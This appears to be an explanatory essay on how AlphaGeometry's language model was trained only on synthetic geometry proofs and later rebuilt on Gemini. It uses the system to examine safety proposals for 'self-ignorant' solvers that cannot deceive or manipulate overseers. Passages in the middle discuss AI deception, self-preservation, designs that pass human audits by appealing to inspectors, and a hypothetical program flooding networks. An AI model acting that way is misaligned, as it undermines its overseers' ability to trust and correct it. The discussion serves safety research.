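# AlphaGeometry's language model: trained only on synthetic proofs, then rebuilt on Gemini

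## What is a self-ignorant problem solver, and why is AlphaGeometry an example?

AlphaGeometry is a program that proves theorems in plane geometry, the geometry of points, lines and circles. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in January 2024. It solved 25 of a set of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, which is close to the average for a gold medallist. A symbolic engine derives facts from a figure by fixed rules. When the engine gets stuck, a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next symbol in a sequence, adds new points to the figure.

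The language models behind chatbots learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which teaches them a good deal about people, computers and language models. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained AlphaGeometry's language model only on 100 million geometry proofs that a program had generated from random figures. Nothing in those proofs could have taught it who built it, what a computer is, or that olympiads exist. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, uses language models built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family. Some people in AI safety care whether the lack of human text held the first system back or whether its developers gave up that approach for other reasons.

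### A proof, an added point and an engine

The theorem to prove is that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC have the same length, then the base angles, at B and C, are equal. This looks obvious, but each step of a proof must follow from something already established, and the triangle alone provides little to start from.

We can add a point D at the midpoint of BC and join it to A. This makes two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. We are given that AB equals AC, BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and both triangles share the side AD. Triangles whose three sides match are congruent, so the angle ABD equals the angle ACD. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C of the original triangle, which completes the proof.

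D is an auxiliary construction, a point that is not in the problem statement but is necessary for the proof. Trinh and colleagues use the same midpoint in their opening illustration of how AlphaGeometry works.

Once D is in place, the rest is routine work that a program can do. The symbolic engine has a list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this fact holds as well". It applies the rules to everything established so far, adds the facts that follow, and repeats. It also uses an algebraic procedure, which writes equalities between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and combines them to get new ones. For instance, a − b = b − c gives 2b = a + c, and d − c = a − d gives 2d = a + c, so the procedure adds b = d to the list of facts. That new fact may then allow another geometric rule to apply. The engine is usually called DDAR, after its deductive database of rules and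 its algebraic reasoning. It stops when neither part produces anything new, which according to Trinh and colleagues takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

Once the engine has derived every fact its rules can reach from the given figure, running it longer is useless. If the theorem is not among those facts, the figure needs another point. Choosing that point is the hard part of geometry for a machine, because there are infinitely many options. Earlier programs relied on handwritten heuristics, such as extending one side of a right angle when its two sides are equal.

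AlphaGeometry leaves the choice to its language model, in a loop:

1. The engine derives all it can from the figure. If the theorem appears, the program stops.
2. If not, the language model receives the problem statement, together with any points already added, and outputs one more construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram.
3. The engine runs again on the larger figure, and the loop repeats until a proof appears or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

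In practice the program follows many candidate constructions in parallel.

The isosceles triangle is only a teaching example. Newclid's *Rules*, the documentation of a later project that extends AlphaGeometry's engine, lists the base-angle theorem among the rules inherited from the original system. A real run should therefore finish on the first pass, without adding a midpoint. For an olympiad problem such as Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO, however, the language model had to add three auxiliary points. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* (2024), counts 109 logical steps in the full solution.

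This division of labour keeps the language model's job very small. It doesn't have to argue for the points it suggests or be right about them. A useless point wastes computing time, but it can't make the system accept a false theorem, because the engine makes every deduction.

### What goes into a language model, and when

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training from scratch means starting with random weights, so everything the finished model has learned comes from the data in that one training run. Text pretraining is earlier training on human-written text, usually a large amount from the web. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on narrower data.

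Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights rather than erasing them. If developers pretrain a model on the web and then fine-tune it on geometry proofs, much of what it learned from the web may survive, even if it outputs only geometry from then on. A model's output is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned.

Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch. Each training example was a single string containing a theorem's premises, conclusion and proof, written in a small formal notation, the geometry language. They use "pretraining" for the first phase, which covered all 100 million synthetic proofs. They then fine-tuned the model on the roughly 9 million proofs that contain auxiliary constructions. "First-phase training" is a less misleading name than "pretraining", because neither phase used human text.

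### Self-ignorance and its neighbours

A problem solver is self-ignorant if it has learned nothing about itself, AI systems or its situation because its training data contained no information about them. A chatbot trained to deny all knowledge of AI would not qualify, because the information would still be in its weights.

Self-ignorance is different from the absence of human text in training, though people often confuse them. A system can have either one without the other. A model trained only on a library that ends in 1900 could be self-ignorant despite having read millions of pages on how people bargain, flatter and lie, because none of those pages would mention neural networks. A robot controller that learns by trial and error in a simulated room has read nothing, but its training is full of the consequences of its own movements, and it may well come to represent those movements as a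 special category.

Situational awareness is a separate concept that refers to a model's knowledge that it is an AI model and of how people train, test and use it. A model might have learned many facts about AI systems, even the one it is part of, and still lack situational awareness because nothing connects those facts to itself.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) gives the clearest picture of that last case. Byrnes imagined an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, that learns to predict all the data on the internet but builds a model of the world with no "me" in it. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may have learned from news stories that an AI project uses this supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it is that project. The oracle has facts about itself, but only in the third person, so it is not self-ignorant in the sense defined above but still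 lacks situational awareness.

AlphaGeometry's language model is a simpler case because it has no source of information about itself. Its training data contained no human text, only strings describing points, lines, circles and the relations between them, so it had nothing from which to form an idea of being an AI model. It can't pick up that idea in use either, because its input is only a geometry problem and some added points. This makes it a very clear example of self-ignorance in a system that does something difficult.

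### Why some safety researchers wanted such systems

Interest in self-ignorant problem solvers comes from a worry that AI systems could deceive their overseers. To do that, a system would need to know something about its overseers, and probably also that they could correct it or switch it off. Without that information, deception should be much harder.

Byrnes thought manipulation, deception and self-preservation were out of the question for a system with no information that it is a physical computation in the world. People would ask the oracle for the least improbable scenario in which, say, somebody discovers a cure for cancer, and then test the cure. He expected two drawbacks. Such a system seemed incompatible with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions and which many researchers thought was the way to build the most capable AI. It would also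 need a person to act on its answers. He considered both drawbacks acceptable, and called the proposal preliminary brainstorming.

Readers of the post raised two kinds of objection. One commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone could build it. A system predicts the world better if it accounts for its own effects on it, so training may produce a self-model even if the designers don't want one. Byrnes conceded that one of his own examples was less clear than he had thought. This seems to me the stronger objection to his design, because the data he proposed to use contains so much about AI. It is much weaker against a system whose data contains nothing about AI.

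The other objection was that harmful behaviour does not require self-knowledge. Evolution has none, yet it produces organisms that are very good at preserving themselves. One commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros, stumbles on a security hole, and goes on to flood computer networks without ever representing a network. The defence was that stumbling on a trick and then repeating it is different from planning it in advance. Planning to affect the real world requires a model of the real world. A chess program has no such model, so it can plan only what happens on the board.

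AlphaGeometry is like the chess program in this respect. It also had little chance to stumble on behavior that training would reinforce, because its language model learned to predict a fixed collection of proofs. None of the model's outputs could earn it a reward or change its later training data.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, also from 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant started instead with what a system learns about people. By a human model they meant any learned model of human preferences, approval or thinking, and they urged researchers to put more work into safe AI that does without one. Their main argument was that human models make audits less informative. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may pass inspection because it is good or only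 because it appeals to the inspectors. A design that looks good is better evidence of a good design if the system has no such model. They compared this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, which makes the student's mark a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

They also argued that if a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, it is better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences. They added that a system with a good psychological model of people differs only slightly in design from one that uses the model to manipulate them.

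Geometry is at the far end of this scale. A computer can check each step of a proof, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether a person finds it persuasive. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGeometry's random figures are close to an extreme version of such an environment.

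A 2020 proposal called STEM AI turned the idea into a plan for very capable systems. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything outside those problems. In the debate that followed, the case for the plan increasingly rested on oversight. An inspector may be able to tell whether a network is reasoning about physics or about people, but telling an innocent model of people from a manipulative one looks far harder, so it may be safer to keep both out.

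### What they thought it would cost

The advocates were fairly open about the drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant gave theorem proving as an example of a task that does not depend on humans, then asked what good solving it would do. Someone with a superb theorem prover would still have to work out how to turn theorems into a better future, and translate useful tasks into problems the prover can take. STEM AI has a similar problem. It could not help make other AI systems safe, since its own safety depends on not representing people or what they want, but it might produce technology that makes those other systems easier to build.

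Completely separating a system from humans is also hard. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. AlphaGeometry avoids most of this information because its data generator used no human-designed problems and picked its constructions uniformly at random. But people wrote the list of constructions it picked from, which includes long-standing favourites of geometers such as the centroid of a triangle.

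Critics of the later proposals also doubted that the protection would last as systems became much more capable. A scientific AI with goals of its own would have a reason to acquire resources, and therefore to learn about the outside world and eventually about people. The protection would then be gone, because ignorance that comes from the training data lasts only as long as the system has no way of finding things out. This is not a concern for a program whose only output is a point in a figure, but the proposals were about systems that could transform whole industries.

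The main drawback of a self-ignorant system is that it may perform worse. Kumar and Garrabrant allowed that modelling humans might be the best way to do well at many tasks, because the human skills one wants to reproduce may be hard to separate from everything else about humans. Sceptics of STEM AI argue that learning to reason without human examples would mean something like rerunning evolution, when a system could just learn from people. If the sceptics are right, a self-ignorant system will do worse than one trained on human writing, and competing developers will not build it.

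AlphaGeometry can help show how much ignorance limits a problem solver, at least in one narrow field, but it is evidence of little else in the debate. Its good behaviour is almost no evidence about whether ignorance makes AI safe, because a program that can only add points to figures would be harmless even if it had read every book on AI.

### Scarce data, not safety

The reason Trinh and colleagues give for building AlphaGeometry this way is a shortage of proofs to learn from, not a wish to make it self-ignorant. Theorem-proving models usually learn from human proofs translated into a form that a machine can check, and in most of mathematics this translation takes a lot of work. The problem is worse in geometry. General-purpose proof languages such as Lean contained very few geometry examples, and specialised geometry languages cannot express many human proofs, such as those that use complex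 numbers. Trinh and colleagues avoided the shortage by generating theorems and proofs with a program.

Google DeepMind gave the same reason in its announcement: "sidestepping the data bottleneck". Neither document mentions safety. The long-term goal in the announcement is to build systems that generalise across mathematical fields and develop the reasoning that general AI will depend on, which is close to the opposite of a sandbox.

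The developers also valued synthetic data because it helped them avoid contamination. A model trained on web text may have read the solutions to old olympiad problems, which makes its scores on them hard to interpret. Trinh and colleagues raise this doubt about GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used for comparison. AlphaGeometry 2's developers continued to generate its problems from random figures, partly to rule out such contamination. This concern justifies keeping olympiad problems out of the training data, but not excluding everything else that people have written.

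So the first system's self-ignorance was an unintended by-product, and nobody needed an argument for giving it up when Google DeepMind rebuilt the system on Gemini. This makes the move hard to interpret. Perhaps a model that had seen only synthetic proofs lacked something that human mathematics could supply, and the developers wanted to add it. That would slightly support the sceptics of STEM AI. Or perhaps Gemini was convenient, because it offered a ready-made training pipeline and a better network design, with human text as an optional extra. If ignorance limited the model, one pretrained on text should solve more problems than one that starts from random weights and learns from the same synthetic proofs. If the motive was convenience, the two should solve about the same number. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*,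 trained models of both kinds.

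## How was the first language model trained without any human text?

Every language model in AlphaGeometry and its successor learned from synthetic proofs, and Trinh and colleagues devised the method for producing them. Their program starts with a random figure and derives every fact it can about the figure. For each fact, it then works backwards to a problem whose answer is that fact. Because the program has the solution before it has the problem, it never has to solve anything difficult and needs no examples from people.

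### From a random figure to a theorem

The program builds a figure step by step, each time adding a randomly chosen construction, such as the midpoint of two existing points or the incentre of a triangle (the centre of the circle that touches all three sides). Each new object depends only on objects already in the figure, which keeps the premises consistent. If the program instead picked geometric statements at random, it would keep producing contradictions, such as a triangle with two right angles.

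Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises in this way. Suppose one of them describes six points:

- A, B and C, placed at random
- D, where the line through B perpendicular to AC crosses the line through C perpendicular to AB
- E, where AC meets BD
- F, the midpoint of AB

The symbolic engine now derives every fact its rules can reach. One is that AD is perpendicular to BC. An altitude of a triangle is a line from one corner at right angles to the opposite side, and D is the point where two altitudes cross, so this is the well-known theorem that the third altitude also passes through D. Another derived fact is that F is equally far from A and E. Each fact can become a separate training example.

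To turn a fact into a theorem, the program must find the premises that the fact depends on. The engine records which earlier facts each new fact came from, and the program follows these records back to the premises, a step Trinh and colleagues call traceback. In our figure, tracing back the fact about AD and BC leads to the definitions of D and E but not to F, so the program leaves F out of the problem.

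A fact often has more than one justification, and the program looks for a small one. If the engine has recorded a = b, b = c, c = d and a = d, the last record is enough to justify a = d, and there is no need to go through b and c. Algebraic facts take more work. The program writes the known equations as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per variable, and the equation it wants to justify as a vector t. It then looks for non-negative whole numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, which count how many times to add or subtract equation i:

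minimise Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ) subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = t

Suppose the engine has the equations a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, and has derived 2d = 2b. With everything on one side, the first two equations become a − 2b + c = 0 and −a − c + 2d = 0. Their sum is 2d − 2b = 0. The derivation doesn't use the equation containing e, so traceback leaves it out.

When points share a line or a circle, finding the smallest justification is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. The program uses an approximation in these cases.

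### Moving a point from the premises to the proof

At this stage the program has a theorem about five points, A to E, which the engine can prove without help because E is one of the premises. A language model trained on such examples would learn to write proofs that the engine can already find.

To make the data useful, the program next works out which premises are needed just to state the conclusion. "AD is perpendicular to BC" mentions A, B, C and D, and the definition of D mentions only A, B and C. Only the proof needs E, so the program deletes E from the premises and makes its construction the first step of the proof. Trinh and colleagues use the term "dependency difference" for the part that moves.

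The engine can't solve the remaining problem alone. The documentation for AlphaGeometry's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes a run on this theorem. Given only A, B, C and D, the engine runs out of new facts on its second pass and stops. After the language model adds E, the engine finds a proof almost at once.

Finding E from the problem is hard, but creating the problem from the full figure is easy, because the program only has to hide a point already known to be useful. The language model trains on the hard direction, using examples that each give a problem without E, followed by the construction of E. To predict the construction well, the model has to learn something about which points help with which problems.

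By contrast, the fact that F is as far from E as from A gives an example of pure deduction. This fact mentions E, whose definition involves A, B, C and D, so stating the theorem requires every point that the proof uses, and no point is moved from the statement into the proof. About 91% of the final training set is of this kind.

A last check removes unnecessary constructions, which would otherwise have taught the model to suggest useless points. Even if each step of a proof rests on as few facts as possible, the proof as a whole may include a point it doesn't need, and Trinh and colleagues found many such proofs in their data. The program tries deleting every subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine each time, and keeps the smallest version that still reaches the conclusion. The number of subsets doubles with every extra point, and Chervonyi and colleagues call the search infeasible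 for larger figures.

### The finished training string

The program writes each theorem as a single line of symbols, with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. In the geometry language, T means that two lines are perpendicular and C means that three points lie on one line. The premises of our theorem start by naming the points a, b and c, which have no conditions attached. The entry for d is longer:

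`d : T a b c d 00 T a c b d 01`

It sets two conditions: ab is perpendicular to cd, and ac is perpendicular to bd. The numbers 00 and 01 are labels, so that later steps can refer back to these facts. The conclusion follows a question mark:

`? T a d b c`

Next comes a marker that calls for a new point, and then the construction of E, on the lines ac and bd:

`e : C a c e 02 C b d e 03 ;`

The rest of the string contains the engine's deductions. The published run prints nine, which form a short argument. BD is perpendicular to AC, so all the angles at E are right angles. Since CD is also perpendicular to AB, the angle at A in triangle ABE equals the angle at D in triangle DCE. The two triangles therefore have the same shape, so EB : EC = EA : ED. Because of this ratio and the right angles at E, triangles BEC and AED also have the same shape. Matching their angles shows that AD is perpendicular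 to BC.

Trinh and colleagues use the same theorem to illustrate their method, though in their figure two points move into the proof instead of one.

### How much data, and how hard

The generator ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced roughly 500 million proofs. Many proved the same theorem with its parts in a different order, so the program put each one into a standard form and removed the repeats. That left 100 million proofs, 9 million of which contain at least one auxiliary construction.

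Random sampling rediscovered nearly 20 theorems that appear in the problem collection of JGEX, an older geometry program, and these became part of the training data. The collection contains mostly well-known theorems and problems of moderate difficulty. Trinh and colleagues attribute the overlap to composite constructions such as "take the centroid", which make random figures likely to contain the elements of a classical theorem. Most of the generated theorems look unlike those in textbooks, because the sampler does not favour symmetrical or attractive figures.

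The data contained none of the 30 olympiad problems later used as a test. Hard examples were scarce. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs, some 50,000, are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test problems. This scarcity matters less because the engine writes the long chains of deduction and the language model has to supply only a few points.

### The model and its two training phases

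The language model is a transformer, the standard network design for predicting sequences. It has 12 layers and 151 million parameters (weights, not counting those that convert symbols to numbers and back). Its vocabulary has 757 symbols, and it can process 1,024 of them at a time. More than 90% of the training strings are shorter than 200 symbols, so Trinh and colleagues packed several into each input.

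The AlphaGeometry team did not tune the network's settings. They took most of them from the defaults of Meliad, a Google software library, and chose round numbers for the length of training. A better-tuned model of the same kind might have done better, which matters when comparing this one with its successor.

The first training phase ran for 10 million steps. The second, which used only the proofs with auxiliary constructions, ran for another million. The full system solved 25 of the 30 test problems with both phases, 23 with only the first, and 21 with only the second.

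### Searching for a proof

A trained model can suggest a point, but its first suggestion is often wrong. AlphaGeometry therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions alive and drops the rest. In the search code that DeepMind released, each partial solution is the original problem plus the points added so far, and one round of the search goes as follows:

1. For each partial solution, the language model writes 32 different suggestions for the next point, each with a score based on how probable the model makes it.
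2. The program throws out invalid suggestions, such as a point defined by another point that doesn't exist.
3. The engine runs on each figure that remains. If it reaches the conclusion, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the program adds each suggestion's score to the total for the points before it, and keeps the 512 figures with the highest totals for the next round.

The search stops after 16 rounds. The first round extends only one figure, but from the third round on, each round can extend 512 figures, for a total of 16,384 suggestions. A problem that takes all 16 rounds can require about 230,000 runs of the engine.

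The proof of the altitude theorem needed an extra point. In the published run, which allowed only two suggestions, the model gave E a score of −1.10. It gave −1.19 to an intersection of the circle centered at C with radius AB and the circle centered at B with radius AC. The program tried E first, and the engine finished the proof.

Only the language model scores the figures. The engine reports just whether it found a proof, so a figure that brought it very close to one gets no credit for that. Trinh and colleagues compensated with hardware. The system needs four graphics processors and 250 ordinary processors for each problem to stay within the olympiad's time limits.

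### Results on olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 geometry problems from the olympiads since 2000. These are the problems that their geometry language can express, about 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems from those years. The language can't express geometric inequalities, for example.

| Solver | Where new points come from | Solved, out of 30 |
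|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | GPT-4 | 0 |
| Wu's method | needs none | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | none | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with heuristics | handwritten rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, 20% of the training data | its language model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, beam of 8 | its language model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | its language model | 25 |

The average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems, counting a partly correct answer as a fraction of a problem. The USA's olympiad coach graded AlphaGeometry's answers for 2000 and 2015, the years when it solved both geometry problems, and recommended full marks. Those marks would have earned a bronze medal in either year, even with no points on the other four problems.

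Traceback also revealed that part of one test problem, the first from 2004, holds more generally than the translated problem stated. AlphaGeometry proved that three points lie on a line without using the premise that a certain point is a midpoint.

Wu's method, the best earlier solver, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and checks whether the conclusion follows. In theory it can settle all 30 problems, but the polynomials can become too large for a computer's memory. The earlier figure of 10 solved problems was too low. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran the method on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem and solved 15.

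The handwritten heuristics are the fairest comparison for the language model, because both choose points for the same engine. Trinh and colleagues gave the heuristics a similar amount of computing, 250 processors for an hour and a half. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 18 with the heuristics and 25 with the language model. A network trained only on random figures was therefore better at choosing points than the rules experts had written. This result doesn't show that a neural network is essential, since the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that HAGeo, a later solver, also reaches gold-medal level using only heuristics.

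Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, their paper on a rewritten engine, think the language model gets too much credit. They point to a second test set of 231 problems, which includes textbook exercises and famous theorems. The heuristics solve 92.2% of these and AlphaGeometry 98.7%, so the model's advantage shrinks from about 23 percentage points to 6.5. They are right that the engine solves most of the problems by itself, 198 of the 231. But the heuristics fail on only 18 problems, which leaves little room for improvement. AlphaGeometry fails on three, a large difference among the problems hard enough to tell the two apart.

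### What the GPT-4 result means

GPT-4 solved no problems when it wrote the proofs itself, though it had almost certainly read far more about geometry than any olympiad contestant. Trinh and colleagues report that its proofs were full of errors in form and logic. In a second test, GPT-4 replaced the language model and proposed points for the engine in the geometry language, with detailed instructions and worked examples to guide it. The combination solved one more problem than the engine did alone.

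In 2023 and early 2024, GPT-4, a leading model trained on text, was of little use for choosing auxiliary points, while AlphaGeometry's small language model, trained on no human text, was very good at it. But AlphaGeometry's model had also trained on 9 million examples of the exact task in the exact notation, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The comparison therefore shows that training on text about geometry was no substitute for training on the task. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the task would also benefit from text about mathematics. Answering that takes a model with both kinds of training.

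The result also depends on when the models were tested. In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues still reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that a few months later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level at that year's olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and earned full credit on five of the six problems.

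### Less data and less search

Trinh and colleagues also tested the system with less training data and less search. Trained on a random fifth of the data, about 20 million proofs, it still solved 21 problems. It also solved 21 with a beam of 8 instead of 512, and 21 with two rounds of search instead of 16. Each reduced version beat the handwritten heuristics.

On a test of 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They do suggest that the system was well past the point where more of the same data brings large gains, since the last 80 million proofs helped it solve four more problems. A developer who wanted a better model would have had reason to try harder figures, a different network or a different kind of data before generating another 100 million similar proofs.

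### What people still supplied

The model was trained without human proofs or problems, but the programs that generated its training data contained a good deal of human knowledge of geometry.

People chose the vocabulary of the geometry language. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, it has nine basic relations, which cover equal lengths, perpendicular and parallel lines, points on a common line or circle, equal angles and ratios, and angles or ratios with a given value. Anything these relations can't express is missing from the model's training data. Sicca and colleagues note that the system can't represent a segment's length as a number, so it can't use Pythagoras' theorem, which any olympiad contestant would know.

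People also wrote the deduction rules. Newclid's documentation attributes 43 of them to the original system, including standard facts about similar triangles and angles in a circle. Sicca and colleagues found other rules built into the program's code but missing from its rule list. The choice of rules affects what the language model learns, because a point counts as auxiliary only if the engine needs it. Newclid's developers later added the altitude theorem, which wasn't in the original list. If it had been there from the start, the engine could have proved our example in one step, and the model wouldn't have learned to add E from any training string.

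The constructions contain human knowledge too. LMCRC's *Definitions*, a companion page to Newclid's rules, lists the facts each construction gives the engine. The construction for the point where a triangle's altitudes meet supplies all three right angles. Two are enough to fix the point, and the third is the theorem that all three altitudes meet there. Two other constructions exist only because particular problems in the 231-problem set needed them.

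Finally, a person had to translate every test problem into the geometry language before the language model received it, which can mean constructing the figure in a different order. The first problem of the 2000 olympiad starts with two intersecting circles and then adds a line that touches both. The geometry language builds figures point by point, and each point can satisfy at most two conditions, so the translation in AlphaGeometry's code first places the two points where the line touches the circles. It then puts each circle's centre on a perpendicular to the line through one of these points, and finds where the circles meet last.

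## What could the model represent about itself or the program it worked with?

After a person translates a problem, AlphaGeometry's language model receives only a line of symbols. The program may also rename the points. The altitude problem in the released code uses H for the point where the altitudes meet, as geometers usually do. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the program renames it D because the training strings name their points in alphabetical order and the model's input is meant to follow the same order.

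### A vocabulary of points and relations

Trinh and colleagues built the model's 757-symbol vocabulary with SentencePiece, a tool that divides text into units for a language model. They ran it in word mode, so each symbol is a whole word of the geometry language. The strings in the altitude example contained names for points and relations, numbered labels for facts, punctuation and a few markers.

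For AlphaGeometry 2, whose custom vocabularies have a few thousand symbols, Chervonyi and colleagues list the kinds:

| Kind of symbol | Examples |
|---|---|
| Point names | a to z, then a1 to z1 |
| Relations and questions | `coll` (points on one line), `cyclic` (points on one circle), `acompute` (find this angle) |
| Numbers and fractions | 1, 2, 3, a minus sign, a slash |
| Labels for earlier facts | 000 to 999 |
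| Reserved markers | punctuation, and symbols that open a part of the string, such as the proof |

None of these symbols refers to a solver, a user or a test. That is weaker evidence than it seems that the model couldn't represent them, because the network receives each symbol as a row of 1,024 numbers, initially random, and not as its spelling. If the symbol for perpendicular lines had been "Google" instead of T, the model would have learned the same things about perpendicular lines and nothing about Google.

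A model can also learn a regularity that it has no word for. For example, a model trained only on tide tables might learn to track the moon's position.

The AlphaGeometry 2 team also trained models with a general-purpose vocabulary of about 300,000 symbols, the kind that large language models use, and these solved as many olympiad problems as the models with custom vocabularies. A general vocabulary includes symbols for people and computers, but a model trained from random weights on geometry alone never encounters those symbols, so it learns nothing about what they mean. To find out what a model could represent, we have to look at the information in its training data.

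### The engine's limits in the training data

The synthetic proofs contain information about both geometry and the engine that produced them. Trinh and colleagues point out that a good strategy for adding points must depend on the engine that uses them. For instance, our point E is useful only to an engine that lacks the altitude theorem.

A model can learn this from the training strings. After the conclusion, a string introduces a new point only if the engine needed one to prove the theorem, because the data generator had already deleted every unnecessary point. Otherwise, the string goes straight to the engine's deductions. To predict how the string continues, the model therefore has to estimate whether the engine can prove the theorem unaided.

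In the first training phase, about 91% of the strings went straight to deductions, so a model that always predicted a deduction would be right that often. To do better, it would have to distinguish the theorems the engine can prove on its own from those it can't.

This is an inference from the format of the strings, and nobody seems to have measured how well the model makes the distinction. AlphaGeometry doesn't use the estimate, because its search program writes the marker for a new point and the model only fills in which point.

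In one of AlphaGeometry 2's search methods, the model can add any number of points before it starts writing deductions, so stopping amounts to a forecast that the engine can finish from there. These forecasts can't be very reliable, because Chervonyi and colleagues wanted their models to supply all the necessary points in one call, but in practice they had to call the models again with the earlier points included.

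The models' choice of points is also rough. Without a tree search, they solved 2 of the 26 olympiad problems that need an extra point when the team took only the most probable output, and 9 when it took 32 varied samples.

The models learned much more about what a single deduction by the engine looks like than about which points would let the engine reach a distant conclusion. Because the training strings contain whole proofs, Chervonyi and colleagues could have their models try to prove the olympiad problems without the engine. They then checked each deduction by giving a fresh copy of the engine only the premises of that step and the one rule that step cited. The models made few grammatical mistakes and most of their steps were correct, but they could not produce complete proofs. Small and large models did about equally well.

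### Did practice on the engine's deductions help?

Trinh and colleagues' evidence for the first AlphaGeometry comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. When they skipped the first training phase, the only one with proofs made up purely of the engine's deductions, the number of solved problems fell from 25 to 21. They conclude that learning to predict the engine's deductions makes the model better at choosing points for it.

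I find this plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. Skipping the first phase removed 91 million proofs, so the model saw far fewer different theorems, and it cut training from 11 million steps to 1 million. By a rough count from the batch size, the shorter run still went through its 9 million proofs at least 25 times, so the lack of variety probably hurt the model more than the shorter training did.

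The drop is also the same size as the one from training on a random fifth of the data. The model seems to solve about four fewer problems when most of the training data is removed, even if plenty of pure deductions remain.

Four problems is also a small difference. Suppose the full system solved everything that the version without the first phase solved, plus four more problems. If the two were equally good, which one solved each of those four would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all come out the same way one time in eight.

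A cleaner test would keep the amount of data and training fixed but take the first-phase deductions from an engine with different rules. If the retrained model chose worse points for the original engine, the original model must have learned about that engine and not only about geometry. For now, the way the training strings are built is better evidence than the ablation that the model learned something about the engine.

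### The analysis string

The first AlphaGeometry's model has to hold whatever it learned about the engine in its weights, because its input contains only the problem and any points already added. Chervonyi and colleagues gave AlphaGeometry 2's models some of this information directly. Before a model suggests a point, the program runs the engine and adds an "analysis string" to the problem statement. The string is built from three sets of facts:

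- S1, the facts that the engine can prove from the premises
- S2, the facts that it can prove from the premises if it also assumes the goal
- S3, the facts that hold numerically when the program inspects the diagram

For a true theorem, S1 is part of S2, which is part of S3. The string avoids repetition by listing S1, then the facts in S2 that are not in S1 (S2 − S1), then the facts in S3 that are not in S2 (S3 − S2).

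This small example, worked by hand, uses the six-point figure from the altitude theorem. BD is perpendicular to AC, CD is perpendicular to AB, E is where AC meets BD, and F is the midpoint of AB. The goal is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC with a hypothetical, very weak engine that can only add and subtract angles between lines.

| Fact | Weak engine | AlphaGeometry's engine |
|---|---|---|
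| The angle between BD and CD equals the angle between AC and AB | S1 | S1 |
| AD is perpendicular to BC (the goal) | S2 − S1 | S1 |
| The angle between AD and BD equals the angle between BC and AC | S2 − S1 | S1 |
| F is equally far from A and E | S3 − S2 | S1 |

The weak engine gets the first fact from the premises. Turning AC by 90 degrees gives the direction of BD, and turning AB by 90 degrees gives the direction of CD, so the angle between AC and AB equals the angle between BD and CD. If the engine assumes the goal, the same argument applied to AD and BD gives the third fact. The last fact is about lengths, which this engine can't handle, so only measuring the diagram reveals it.

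The facts in the string from S2 − S1 may offer the model another route to the goal. If the weak engine could find an independent proof of the third fact, it could combine that fact with BD being perpendicular to AC to conclude that AD is perpendicular to BC. Facts in S3 − S2 are true but the engine can't deduce them, so one of them may be the missing step. Chervonyi and colleagues report no run without the string, so we don't know how much it helps.

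In the right-hand column, AlphaGeometry's own engine can prove all four facts, so all of them move into S1. The figure and the theorem are the same as before, so the string changed only because the engine did. The string therefore carries information about the engine as well as about geometry.

If developers gave the engine new rules after training, the first AlphaGeometry's model would presumably keep suggesting points suited to the old engine. AlphaGeometry 2's models would at least receive up-to-date information from the engine, though they might not use it well.

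### Is this a self-model?

A self-model is a system's representation of itself. One can argue that AlphaGeometry 2 has one, but only by treating the language model and the engine as a single system. The string then describes what one part, the engine, can't do, and another part, the language model, uses that description to compensate. People use similar self-knowledge when they reach for a pen because they know they are bad at mental arithmetic.

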